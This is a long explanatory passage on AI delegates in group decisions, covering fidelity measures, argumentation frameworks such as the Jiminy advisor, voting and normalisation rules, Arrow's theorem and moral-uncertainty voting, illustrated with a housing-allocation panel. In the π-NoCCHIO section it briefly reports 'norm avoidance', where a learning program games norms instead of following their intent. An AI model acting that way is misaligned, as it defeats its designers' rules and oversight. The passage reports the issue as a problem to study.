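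They propose instead that a delegate is faithful if putting it in the person's place leaves the outcome equivalent. Write π* for how the real participants behave, π̃ for how they behave when delegates replace some or all of them, and τ for the decision procedure. The procedure produces an outcome ω, and a payoff function Q gives its value to each participant. The measure of infidelity is

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ ),

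where E is the expected value and L measures the difference between the two. In words, one compares the participants' expected payoffs with and without the delegates, and takes the largest difference across all the procedures and payoff functions under consideration. A perfect imitation always passes this test. A delegate with a different writing style also passes, provided that style never affects anyone's payoff.

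Whether a delegate represents its group faithfully depends on how the panel combines the delegates' judgments. Suppose the tenants' delegate gives option A a score of 3 where the tenants would give it 1, but still puts option C first, as they would. This error doesn't affect a vote on first choices, but if the panel adds up the scores, A gets two more points than the tenants would have given it.

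Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on a procedure for finding consensus. Groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted a statement for the group, each participant wrote a critique of the draft, and the model revised it. Participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques. The data came from 2,290 people in 1,662 rounds of this procedure.

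The delegates took over only the critiques. The researchers trained 1-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, on critiques by 1,828 people and tested them on 462 others. To stand in for a new person, the delegate received that person's opinion on the question, the draft statement, and the person's opinions and critiques on other questions. The researchers trained one model to learn how critiques tend to follow from earlier opinions and supplied each individual's record in the prompt, rather than training a separate model for each individual. When the researchers replaced the person's opinions and critiques on other questions with a demographic profile, the small model predicted people's real critiques much less well. Adding the profile to those opinions and critiques made little difference.

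One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained delegate agreed with the draft and gave the same warning. The smaller one also agreed and praised the draft for capturing the nuances of the issue, but it left out the warning.

Untrained delegates significantly lowered the participants' predicted agreement with the final statements, whether they replaced one person or the whole group, while trained delegates lowered it little or not at all. The researchers also used another language model, a large version of PaLM 2, to judge the statements against those that had resulted from the real critiques. When untrained 1-billion-parameter delegates replaced the whole group, their statements fell 30 per cent short of the best attainable result. The larger trained delegates did notably better.

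When a delegate replaced only one person, however, the shortfall was 13 per cent, and the judge rated trained and untrained delegates about equally. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the drafting model ignored unusual critiques. This exposes a weakness in outcome equivalence, because if the procedure ignores a person, any delegate counts as faithful to them, even a delegate that writes nonsense. In theory, taking the largest difference across many procedures guards against this, but the experiment used only one procedure. It also relied on a model to predict what participants would agree with, and Jarrett and colleagues concede that the strongest evidence of fidelity would be endorsement by the people themselves.

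A delegate's fidelity also depends on how much the person tells it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe this with a simple model that they did not test on people. A person's preference is a single number θ, and the delegate begins with a prior μ, the AI's general expectation about people. After the person has revealed some information, the delegate's expected position is

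λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Suppose that μ is 5 and λ is 0.6. The delegate of someone whose preference is 10 will take position 8, while the delegate of someone whose preference is 6 will take position 5.6. Both people revealed equally much, but the error is 2 for the unusual person and 0.4 for the typical one.

Revealing more takes effort, so people have to decide how much to reveal. In the model, two people whose preferences lie on opposite sides of the prior reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision toward their side. Two people on the same side tend to rely on each other's efforts. On the housing panel, the caseworkers and the health service both favour option A, so each might leave the other to explain in detail why need should come first.

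### From reasons to choices

However its viewpoint is encoded, a delegate must use its party's concerns to choose among options roughly as the party would. The study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri tested a general form of this ability. According to Flechtner, language models filled in questionnaires from 24 citizen deliberations, rating considerations about an issue and ranking policies, and the researchers compared their answers with the participants' own. People averaged 0.34 in the study, and the models averaged 0.18.

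Those scores are values of the Deliberative Reason Index. For each pair of respondents, the index compares the correlation between their ratings of the considerations with the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The gap is small if the pair agree on both or disagree on both, and large if they share concerns but want different policies. As Flechtner gives it, the index is 1 minus twice the average gap, so a group can disagree sharply about policy and still score well. Dryzek, Bächtiger and their co-authors applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose during the great majority of them.

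If Kreia Umbelino and Veri used the same formula, the models' score corresponds to an average gap of 0.41 and the people's score to 0.33. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases, and in some of the other five the human score was unusually low. Newer, larger or reasoning-focused models did not do systematically better.

The comparison was not quite even, though, because the people had already deliberated when they filled in the questionnaires, while the models had not seen transcripts of the discussions. In a separate set of twelve assemblies, discussion raised the human index by about 0.10, which is a large part of the 0.16 difference between people and models.

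### Sounding like a party and speaking for it

Suppose the charity is considering a rule that moves households to the bottom of the list if they refuse a flat. The long-waiting families' delegate, which runs on a persona prompt, objects that people who have waited eight years shouldn't lose their place for turning down a damp flat. Several families read the transcript and recognise their own complaints. The charity then asks all 60 people in these families, and 45 support the rule because refusals hold up the queue. The delegate sounded like the families but failed to predict that most of them would support the rule.

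Even if the delegate predicted the families' answers almost perfectly, it would have no authority to accept the rule for them, because no family appointed it or can dismiss it. Similarly, a pollster who knows exactly how someone will vote may not cast that person's ballot. Conversely, an elected tenants' representative can vote against what most members would have chosen and still speak for them.

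Researchers can test whether a delegate resembles the party it speaks for, as Wang and colleagues did by comparing answers, and whether it predicts that party's choices, as the survey tests did. The authority to speak for a party has to come from the party itself. At a minimum, its members would need to agree to the delegate, see what it argues on their behalf, and be able to correct or withdraw it. Jarrett and colleagues don't claim this authority for their delegates, which are meant to simulate decisions, not to replace the people accountable for them.

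*HABERMOLT* (2026) studies an arrangement closer to real authorisation, in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their human users. A user who chooses to send an agent gives it some authority, but that authority may not cover a concession the user never saw. According to the paper, the design problems raised by this kind of delegation are poorly understood.

These demands change when a delegate stands for a line of argument. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* draws on "discursive representation", which concerns how a discussion represents arguments, values and ways of reasoning rather than who takes part. An argument has no members who could appoint a delegate, so its delegate only needs to state it well and draw the right conclusions from it. The charity could use the families' delegate this way to make sure someone argues that long waits should count,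 but it could not then report that the families had agreed to the result.

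## Combining delegates by argument

If a delegate's task is to make sure somebody argues for long waits, the panel needs a way to decide which arguments hold up once the other delegates have replied. Formal argumentation, a branch of AI, offers one. Most of it builds on a framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. It determines which arguments someone can accept together, without taking into account what they are about or how convincing they are.

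### A three-argument example

Suppose the charity is allocating one flat by longest wait, and the delegates have put forward three arguments about one family:

- a: The family should get the flat, because it joined the list nine years ago.
- b: The family left the list for a year, so the years before that don't count.
- c: The family left because a parent was in hospital, and a medical absence doesn't cancel earlier years.

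Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. In symbols, the framework is a pair (Args, R) with Args = {a, b, c} and R = {(b, a), (c, b)}, where each pair in R lists the attacker first.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. Five of the eight possible sets qualify: the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}.

A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {a} is not admissible because it doesn't defend a against b, and {b} is not admissible because it doesn't defend b against c. That leaves the empty set, {c} and {a, c} as the admissible sets.

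A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. Nothing attacks c, so even the empty set defends it, but the empty set doesn't contain c and so isn't complete. The set {c} isn't complete either, because it defends a by attacking b but doesn't contain a. That leaves {a, c} as the only complete extension, so the family gets the flat.

Many frameworks have several complete extensions. The grounded extension is the smallest one, and a preferred extension is one that no larger complete extension contains. Suppose the housing office disputes the hospital story, so that b and c now attack each other. The complete extensions are then the empty set, {b} and {a, c}. The grounded extension is the empty set, which leaves the decision about the flat open. The preferred extensions are {b} and {a, c}, which support opposite decisions.

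Grounded and preferred extensions can both fail to give a panel a single decision. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) note in *The Jiminy Advisor* that the grounded extension is always unique and efficient to compute but easily leads to an empty recommendation. They use preferred extensions in their main example and look for ways to choose among them when there are several.

### The teenager's marijuana

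In the original smart-home design, Liao and colleagues build five arguments from the stakeholders' norms and the house's observations. Arguments based on norms carry the values attached to those norms, while factual arguments carry none.

| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Don't alert the police. Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the house should alert the parents, and once it has done so it should not alert the police. | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
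| B | Law | Alert the police. A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and the police should know about illegal behaviour. | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Don't alert the police. The company should do good to its customers, which means not reporting them unless the law requires it. | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | Teenager | If the marijuana is for a medical purpose, it doesn't follow that smoking it is illegal. | None |
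| E | House's observations | The smoking is recreational. | None |

A and B attack each other because their conclusions contradict, and so do B and C. D attacks B's step from smoking to illegality, not its premises that the teenager is smoking and that the police should hear about crimes. E attacks D's assumption that the smoking has a medical purpose.

Nothing attacks E, so every complete extension contains E and excludes D, which E attacks. The remaining attackers of B are A and C. The set {B, E} is admissible because B attacks A and C in return and E attacks D. The set {A, C, E} is also admissible because A and C attack B in return. These are the two preferred extensions, and they differ on whether to report the marijuana to the police. The grounded extension is {E}, which settles that the marijuana isn't medical but not whether to report it.

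To choose between the two, Liao and colleagues assume an ordering of the values. From highest to lowest, it runs legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. {B, E} promotes legality and health, while {A, C, E} promotes everything on the list except legality. An ordering of single values doesn't yet rank sets of values, so the system also needs a rule for comparing sets. The paper considers two, for any sets V₁ and V₂:

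- Democratic: V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if, for every value in V₂, V₁ contains one that ranks at least as high.
- Elitist: V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if V₂ contains some value that every value in V₁ equals or outranks.

Under the democratic rule, {B, E} wins because legality matches or outranks everything in the other set, and nothing in that set matches legality. The house therefore alerts the police. Under the elitist rule, the two sets tie because both contain health, which every other value equals or outranks, so the house still has two answers.

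When the values are ranked in a single order, as here, the democratic rule amounts to comparing the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule to comparing the lowest. The name "democratic" is therefore misleading, because responsibility, privacy, autonomy and the customer's good cannot outweigh legality even when combined. If responsibility ranked above legality, the same five arguments would lead the house not to call the police.

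This also limits how well the arguments can explain the decision. The house can usefully tell the teenager that it rejected the medical argument because it observed recreational use. But the arguments alone give a circular explanation, in which B stands because A and C fail, and A and C fail because B stands. The full explanation avoids this only because it also cites the ranking of legality.

### Three steps to a recommendation

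The 2023 version drops the fixed ordering of values, because the stakeholders may not agree on one. Liao and colleagues compare them to countries in international law, none of which outranks the others. Their system, the Jiminy advisor, first works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend separately. If the recommendations clash, it takes up to three steps, in this order:

1. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one framework and checks whether the attacks among them already settle the dilemma.
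2. It pools the stakeholders' norms, so that it can build new arguments from one stakeholder's norm and another's.
3. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in this kind of situation.

The new version also separates three kinds of norm. Some impose obligations, some grant permissions that defeat conflicting obligations, and some determine how things are classified, such as whether a remark counts as blasphemy.

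The main example changes from a smart home to a smart speaker that picks up signs of a grave danger to society. Taken separately, the law's norms require the speaker to comply with the law, the user's require it to protect privacy, and the manufacturer's require it to collect data without permission. The user also has a norm in favour of reporting grave dangers, but the privacy norm defeats it. Each recommendation conflicts with the other two.

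The first step reduces the conflict to two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the danger, and in the other, it protects privacy.

The second step combines two norms that had no effect on their own. The manufacturer's norms establish that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law's norms require companies doing business there to comply with the GDPR, the European data-protection regulation. Together they produce an argument for complying with the GDPR that neither stakeholder could have constructed alone. Pooling makes things worse here, because there are now three preferred extensions. Liao and colleagues also give a variant that replaces the GDPR norm with a legal norm permitting such companies not to protect privacy. Pooling then creates an exception that defeats the arguments both for privacy and for collecting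 data without permission. Only one extension remains, and the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger.

The original example requires the third step. Its sample rules rank the law above the manufacturer when a device collects data, the law above the user when there is a critical danger, and the user above the law when there isn't. One extension remains, in which the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the danger. In other cases, several extensions can remain even after this step, which is one form of deadlock.

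Under the earlier value ordering, the smart home called the police about a teenager smoking marijuana. Liao and colleagues don't rerun the case under the new design, but the sample rules would reverse the result. The teenager's smoking is not a critical danger to society, so the family would outrank the law, A would defeat B, and the house wouldn't call the police.

The third step guards against stakeholders who try to promote themselves. Suppose a rule gives the law priority in life-threatening situations, and the law's own norms classify the situation as life-threatening. Without a safeguard, that classification could give the law priority, and the priority could then protect the classification from challenge. The advisor therefore requires the classification to survive the other stakeholders' arguments before any priority takes effect.

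Not every step has to run. Each one can increase the number of candidate extensions exponentially, so a self-driving car might use the best recommendation available when time runs out. In sensitive applications, the stakeholders might prefer to stop at the first step that resolves the dilemma, which avoids ranking anyone unless necessary.

### Learning from the verdicts

Jiminy recommends an action in advance, which is difficult when the action's outcome is uncertain. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, Benoît Alcaraz connects Jiminy to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The resulting system, π-NoCCHIO, evaluates the situation after the program has acted.

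The delegates now argue about whether the current situation is an exception to a norm, one norm at a time, rather than about what to do. In Alcaraz's example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's delegate argues that taxis are an exception unless they are out of service. The law enforcement delegate argues that the exception does not apply if there is a parking spot nearby or the road is high-speed.

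Suppose a taxi in service stops on an ordinary street. If there is no parking spot nearby, no argument attacks the taxi exception, so the exception defeats the norm and the program gets a score of 0. If there is a spot, the argument that one is available defeats the exception, which restores the norm, and the program gets −1 for a violation. The program keeps its estimate of future violations separate from its estimate of future reward. Alcaraz warns against merging them, because a large enough reward could then make a violation worthwhile.

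When two arguments attack each other, π-NoCCHIO breaks the tie with a fixed ranking of the stakeholders, which the 2023 Jiminy was designed to avoid. If the norm's status is still undecided, the system treats the norm as not applying, and the program gets no penalty. This fallback favours whichever stakeholder wants the norm lifted. Learning also creates a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, where the program learns to game the norms instead of following them as their designers intended.

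### Debate between language models

KITA AI, the policy tool that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe, applies Dung's framework to delegates that run on language models. Its debate engine separates each proposal into a claim, the grounds for it, and the principle that connects the grounds to the claim, a format the philosopher Stephen Toulmin developed in 1958. The delegates then debate in a formal dialogue game, which has fixed rules about who may respond to what.

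An objection must quote the argument it targets, and the system treats unanswered objections as conceded. The delegates' moves form a graph of arguments and attacks, which the system uses to determine whether they agree, instead of asking them. An objection that is still standing therefore remains even if a delegate politely says it is satisfied.

The concession rule is in the spirit of Dung's work, whose motto is the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". The rule keeps a debate from stalling, but silence is weak evidence of agreement. A delegate may leave an objection unanswered because its model failed to detect it, even if the people it represents would have had a good reply. On the housing panel, an unanswered claim that long-waiting families already have adequate homes would count as conceded, even if several of those families were living with damp.

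### Whether argument avoids counting heads

In the smart home, argument gives a different result from a vote. A vote would go two to one against calling the police, because the parents and the manufacturer oppose it and only the law supports it. But under the value ordering and the democratic rule, the law prevails.

Duplicating a delegate doesn't help either. If ten manufacturers each repeated argument C, there would still be two preferred extensions promoting the same values as before, so the outcome wouldn't change. This is an advantage over giving every delegate an equal vote.

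Alcaraz gives another reason to prefer argument to majority voting. If the stakeholders judge a case separately and then vote, none of them can share a highly relevant argument that might have changed the others' minds. The teenager's argument shows how much a single point can matter. If the house had no evidence that the smoking was recreational, E would disappear and nothing would attack D. D would then defeat B, and the only preferred extension would be {A, C, D}. The house would not involve the police, however many delegates supported the law, and it would not need to rank values to reach that decision.

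So argument does avoid head-counting, but it can't settle every kind of disagreement by itself. When the dispute is about a fact, a classification or an exception, one argument can defeat another. When the parents' wishes and the law directly conflict, the arguments for each attack each other, and the framework can identify the conflict but not resolve it. The legal argument prevails in the original case because somebody ranked legality first, not because the exchange showed it was better.

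The number of delegates on a side can also matter again when language models do the arguing. Ten delegates would probably not repeat a single argument word for word, so they would have more chances to find an objection that the other side fails to answer. Under KITA AI's rule, each unanswered objection counts as conceded.

### Who ranks the values

The most serious objection to these systems is that they need a ranking of values, and whoever supplies it decides the hardest cases. In the original paper, certification authorities would provide the rankings when they approve a device for sale, and users could set their own where little is at stake. The paper also suggests a possible further layer of argument about the ranking itself, but that layer could also end in a stand-off and would then need its own ranking.

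The 2023 version is easier to defend because it uses priorities only as a last resort, ties them to circumstances, and prevents stakeholders from activating their own. It also makes the ranking visible. A vote with equal weights also decides how much each stakeholder's view counts, but that decision is easier to overlook. Still, Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied the priority rules. For the housing panel, a rule that the health service outranks the tenants' association when a life is at risk might be widely accepted. But a rule for ordinary cases, where need and waiting time conflict, would be as contentious as the allocation itself.

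### Writing down the norms

Somebody also has to turn each stakeholder's views into formal norms. Laws already exist as text, but manufacturers and users would have to write a document stating theirs, and Liao and colleagues call the form of that document an open problem. The 2023 paper suggests giving each stakeholder a table of situations and having them fill in a decision for each. Such a table is easy to complete, but it can't cover unforeseen cases.

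The smart-speaker example shows how much can go wrong in formalising arguments. Its language defines "comply with the law" and "protect privacy" as contradicting each other. The final recommendation therefore has the speaker comply with the GDPR while rejecting the argument for protecting its user's privacy, even though the GDPR is a data-protection law. The argumentation engine can't detect the problem because it takes the list of contradictions as given.

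One reply is that other stakeholders can inspect a written norm and object to it. But Alcaraz points out that a manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works or what agreements it has made. Others can also use whatever it discloses against it, so stakeholders may disclose as little as possible. To reduce the work of writing norms by hand, the thesis proposes an algorithm called ARIA, which looks for exceptions to a known norm in records of behaviour. These records show when people depart from a norm, but those departures aren't always justified.

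In a short summary of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues explain why designers don't settle the conflicts before releasing the device, even if they can foresee the situations and write the norms. The stakeholders may change during the device's life. If the house gets new owners, the designer can replace the family's norms and leave the others alone, and the system still has a record of which stakeholder supported which decision.

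### Errors in reading the arguments

Language-model delegates make hand-written norms unnecessary, but a model then has to identify the arguments and the conflicts between them. A single mistake can reverse the result. In the three-argument example, if the model fails to detect that the hospital explanation answers the point about the missing year, c no longer attacks b. The only preferred extension is then {b, c}, and the family loses the flat even though its explanation is on the record and undisputed.

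KITA AI requires each objection to quote the argument it targets, so anyone can check that the argument exists. The quotation doesn't establish that the objection conflicts with that argument. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give no figures for how often the graph is correct, and they want domain experts to interpret the rationales instead of trusting them directly.

The best defence of the method is that its errors are easy to find. A caseworker can check a dozen attacks one at a time to see whether the two statements in each really conflict, which is much easier than judging a long transcript as a whole. The designer could also have the model extract the graph several times and send the case to a person whenever the verdict depends on an attack that appears in only some of the graphs. Missing arguments are harder to catch because the caseworker has to know what the family would have said.

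## Combining delegates by vote

A panel that votes doesn't have to decide which arguments conflict. It needs only each delegate's first choice, ranking or scores, and a rule for counting them. Different rules can produce different results from the same positions.

### Four rules applied to the flats

The housing panel's scores imply three rankings. The caseworkers and the health service rank A (greatest need first) above B (the weighted lottery) and B above C (longest wait first). The long-waiting families and the tenants' association rank them in the opposite order. The housing office ranks B first, then A, then C.

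Plurality counts only first choices. A and C get two each and B gets one, so the panel needs a way to break the tie.

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option a delegate ranks below it. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Option B wins with 6 points, ahead of A with 5 and C with 4.

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, and A beats C by the same margin. The last rule, summed scores, adds up the numbers the delegates gave.

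| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 2 | 1 | 2 | A and C tie |
| Borda count (points) | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Summed scores | 25 | 35 | 23 | B |

The lottery does well under three of the rules because no delegate ranks it last. Plurality counts only first choices, so avoiding last place doesn't help the lottery under that rule.

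### The problem of scale

Adding scores makes sense only if a point from one delegate is worth as much as a point from another. Suppose the families' delegate uses a scale of 0 to 1,000, so that its scores of 0, 7 and 10 become 0, 700 and 1,000. Its ranking and the relative gaps between its scores stay the same, but C now wins with 1,013 points, against 728 for B and 25 for A. C would win if the families' scores were multiplied by anything above 5. The other three rules give the same results as before, because they use only the order of the scores.

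Making every delegate score from 0 to 10 prevents this accident, but it doesn't make the points comparable between delegates. The families' delegate may give a 10 to a policy that ends eight years in a damp flat, while the housing office's delegate may give a 10 to one that is easy to run.

Ethical theories also lack a common scale for their scores. The best-known rule for moral uncertainty, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds the results. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that a utilitarian delegate might count the people harmed, while a deontological one might measure how far the agent caused the harm. No fact determines how many units of one equal a unit of the other. If doing nothing scores 0, scoring an active harm as −1 or as −10 describes the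 same deontological preference, but the choice between those numbers can change what the agent does.

A theory that uses very large numbers can then decide the outcome even if hardly anyone believes it, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person, and the left-hand room has four listed residents, with a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. The utilitarian theory scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, because going left saves two people on average. The deontological theory scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000, because going left abandons someone the robot can see. With 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in deontology, the weighted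 totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, as the deontological theory recommends.

### Normalising the scores

A common remedy is to give every delegate's scores the same spread. The program subtracts a delegate's average score from each of its scores, then divides the results by the standard deviation of those scores. The families' scores of 0, 7 and 10 average 5.67, with a standard deviation of 4.19, so they become −1.35, 0.32 and 1.03. Scores of 0, 700 and 1,000 become the same numbers. After the program does this for all five delegates, the totals are 2.03 for B, −0.70 for A and −1.34 for C, whichever scale the families used.

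*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) implemented a rule of this kind with three small language models trained on examples of utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based judgments. When a theory only ranks the options, the procedure scores each option by the number of options below it minus the number above it. The housing office's ranking would give B 2 points, A 0 and C −2. The procedure then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, weights them by the credence in that theory, and adds them up for each option. The training examples represented the theories poorly. Crowdworkers wrote them, and the utilitarian ones rated only the wellbeing of the person described, not of everyone affected.

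Normalising can also erase real differences in how much each group has at stake. If the health service barely cared and scored the options 5, 5 and 4, the program would stretch those scores to match the spread of the families' scores. A designer can avoid this by measuring each delegate's spread over a representative range of decisions, so that a trivial decision produces weak votes. Takeshita and colleagues used only the options under consideration, because a representative range is hard to choose.

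Szabo and colleagues reject the remedy for a different reason. They argue that a theory's large numbers may reflect the force of its obligations, as with the legal ban on torture whatever the consequences. Their own proposals limit the influence of extreme scores but assume that the theories already share a scale. One discards some of the extremes before averaging. Another, the highest median, orders an option's scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at the midpoint of the credence. In the robot case, each option's median is its utilitarian score, so the robot goes left. On the housing panel, the medians are 6 for B, 4 for A and 2 for C, and multiplying the families' scores by 100 doesn't change them.

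The median has a serious drawback of its own. With only two theories, the one with more than half the credence always wins, even if the option it favors is only slightly better by its own standards and catastrophic by the other's.

The choice between these remedies depends on what the large numbers mean. Normalising corrects an error if the families' 1,000 comes from an arbitrary choice of scale, but it discards information a fair sum would need if the 1,000 reflects how much the flats matter to them. The designer can't tell which is true from the scores alone, and so has to find out how each delegate arrived at them.

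### Arrow's theorem

Rankings avoid the problem of scale, but they have a limit of their own, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he considered only procedures that take rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form. Take at least three options and a finite number of voters, each of whom ranks the options, with ties allowed. No procedure for deriving a collective preference from these rankings can meet all five conditions:

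- Unrestricted domain: the procedure accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective comparison of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two against each other.

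A small change to the housing case shows two of these failures. Suppose the caseworkers and the health service decide that a lottery is an insult to people in urgent need and move B to last place, below C. No delegate has changed how it ranks A against B. But the Borda count, which had B ahead of A by 6 to 5, now has A ahead by 5 to 4, and C wins with 6. The Borda count therefore violates independence.

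Pairwise majority voting does not always produce a social ordering, a consistent ranking of the options. After the same change, B still beats A three to two and A still beats C three to two, but C now beats B four to one, so whichever option the panel picks, a majority prefers another.

Plurality also violates independence. If, in the original case, the families and the tenants' association came to prefer B to C, B would overtake A by three first choices to two, although no delegate had changed its ranking of A against B. Plurality can also violate weak Pareto below first place. If every delegate ranked B first, A second and C third, A and C would tie at zero first choices, although every delegate prefers A to C.

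Adding up scores avoids Arrow's theorem by dropping its starting assumption, that delegates supply only rankings, rather than one of its five conditions. The sum compares A with B using only the scores for A and B, but a point has to mean the same thing for every delegate. If each delegate's scores are normalised by their spread across the current options, the comparison also depends on the scores for C, so independence fails again.

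The theorem is less of a problem for a panel than it may seem, because a panel often needs only one acceptable choice, not a procedure that works for every possible set of rankings. For example, pairwise majority can't produce a cycle as long as none of the five delegates ranks the lottery last. But a designer who relies on that condition has given up unrestricted domain, and needs to know what the panel will do if a delegate does rank the lottery last.

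### Voting by ethical theories

Ecoffet and Lehman studied these trade-offs in reinforcement learning. Their program takes many small actions in sequence, so a vote now can affect the choices available later. Each ethical theory has a fixed credence and a delegate that scores actions.

Their guiding principle, proportional say, requires a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it uses. In their formal version, every delegate gets the same budget and pays the same price for votes, and the program then multiplies each delegate's votes by its theory's credence. If the program instead divided the budget by credence, and the price of votes rose with the square of the number bought, a theory could gain influence by splitting into variants. A utilitarian delegate with 60 per cent credence could buy √0.6, or 0.77, votes, and a deontological delegate with 40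 per cent could buy √0.4, or 0.63. Splitting deontology into two variants with 20 per cent each would give them 0.89 votes between them, enough to outvote the utilitarian delegate.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested two voting methods. In the first, Nash voting, each delegate casts votes of any size for or against every action. The program takes the action with the highest weighted total and reduces each delegate's budget according to the size of its votes. The delegates learn by competing, and the goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where no delegate can do better by changing only its own votes.

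The tests take place on a small grid, where a runaway trolley is heading for X people, with X between 1 and 10. In the simplest version, the agent can divert it into one bystander instead. The utilitarian delegate scores outcomes by the number of people harmed, while the deontological delegate counts only harm the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won whatever the value of X, because each delegate spent its whole budget on its preferred action, even when the difference was small. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the delegates sometimes saved votes for it, and the outcome began to depend on the stakes.

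Another version adds a third option, pushing a large man onto the track. Diverting the trolley now harms two people.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, even when X was large and diverting it was an obvious compromise. The delegate with more credence could always get its preferred option. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the delegates without telling them which theory they would face, the agent sometimes compromised, which suggests that tactical voting partly caused the failure to compromise.

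Their second method, variance voting, removes the tactics by calculating the votes from the theories' scores. In situation s, the program chooses the action a that maximises

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε).

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ is the total score expected under that theory from taking the action and then following the panel's decisions. μᵢ is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, σᵢ² is the theory's average variance across the situations the agent meets, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Averaging the variance over many situations makes a theory's vote stronger when more is at stake.

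It matters that Qᵢ is calculated as if the panel will make the later decisions. In one version of the trolley problem, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. A utilitarian delegate that expected to control every later step might support the lie, even if the panel would then refuse to push the man.

Under variance voting, the result depended on the stakes, and the compromise option won. With ten people on the track and equal credences, applying the formula to this single decision gives scores of 0.49 for diverting the trolley, −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing the man. The method also satisfies the Pareto condition, because an action that scores at least as well as another under every theory, and better under one, must have a higher total.

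But it fails a version of independence, under which adding an option should never make a previously rejected option win. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this by adding a "doomsday" action to the simplest trolley problem. Utilitarianism scores it −300 and deontology −10, so neither would choose it. With ten people on the track, 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and normalisation over this single decision, the case for diverting the trolley has a strength of 1.2 without the doomsday action, and the case against has 0.8. With the doomsday action, the strengths fall to about 0.04 and 0.09, so the agent does nothing. This happens because the utilitarian delegate uses most of its voting power to oppose the doomsday action.

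Deleting the doomsday action fixes this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman know of no general way to identify such options. Nash voting passed this test, but its training was often unstable. They speculate, without proof, that it satisfies independence and violates Pareto. The experiments used simple grids, hand-written scores and one training run per variant. They show that the failures can occur, but not how often a hospital or housing panel would encounter them.

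### Voting on reasons or on verdicts

Under all these rules, delegates vote on what to do. They could instead vote on the reasons and derive the verdict from them, but the two methods can produce different verdicts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, known as the discursive dilemma.

Suppose the charity moves a family to the bottom of its list if and only if the family refused a suitable flat and had fair warning of the penalty. Three delegates consider one refusal.

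| Delegate | Was the flat suitable? | Did the family have fair warning? | Should it lose its place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caseworkers | Yes | No | No |
| Tenants' association | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when every delegate is consistent, a majority can accept both premises of an argument and reject the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting included, can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgments on such linked questions if it lets each voter submit any consistent set of judgments, treats all voters alike and applies the same rule to every proposition.

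If the panel votes on the premises, the family loses its place, although two of the three delegates think the family should keep it. But the charity can give reasons that a majority accepts and apply them to the next case. If the panel votes on the conclusion, the family keeps its place, but the charity can't give a reason that a majority accepts. It couldn't write in a letter that the flat was unsuitable, or that the family had no warning, without contradicting the majority.

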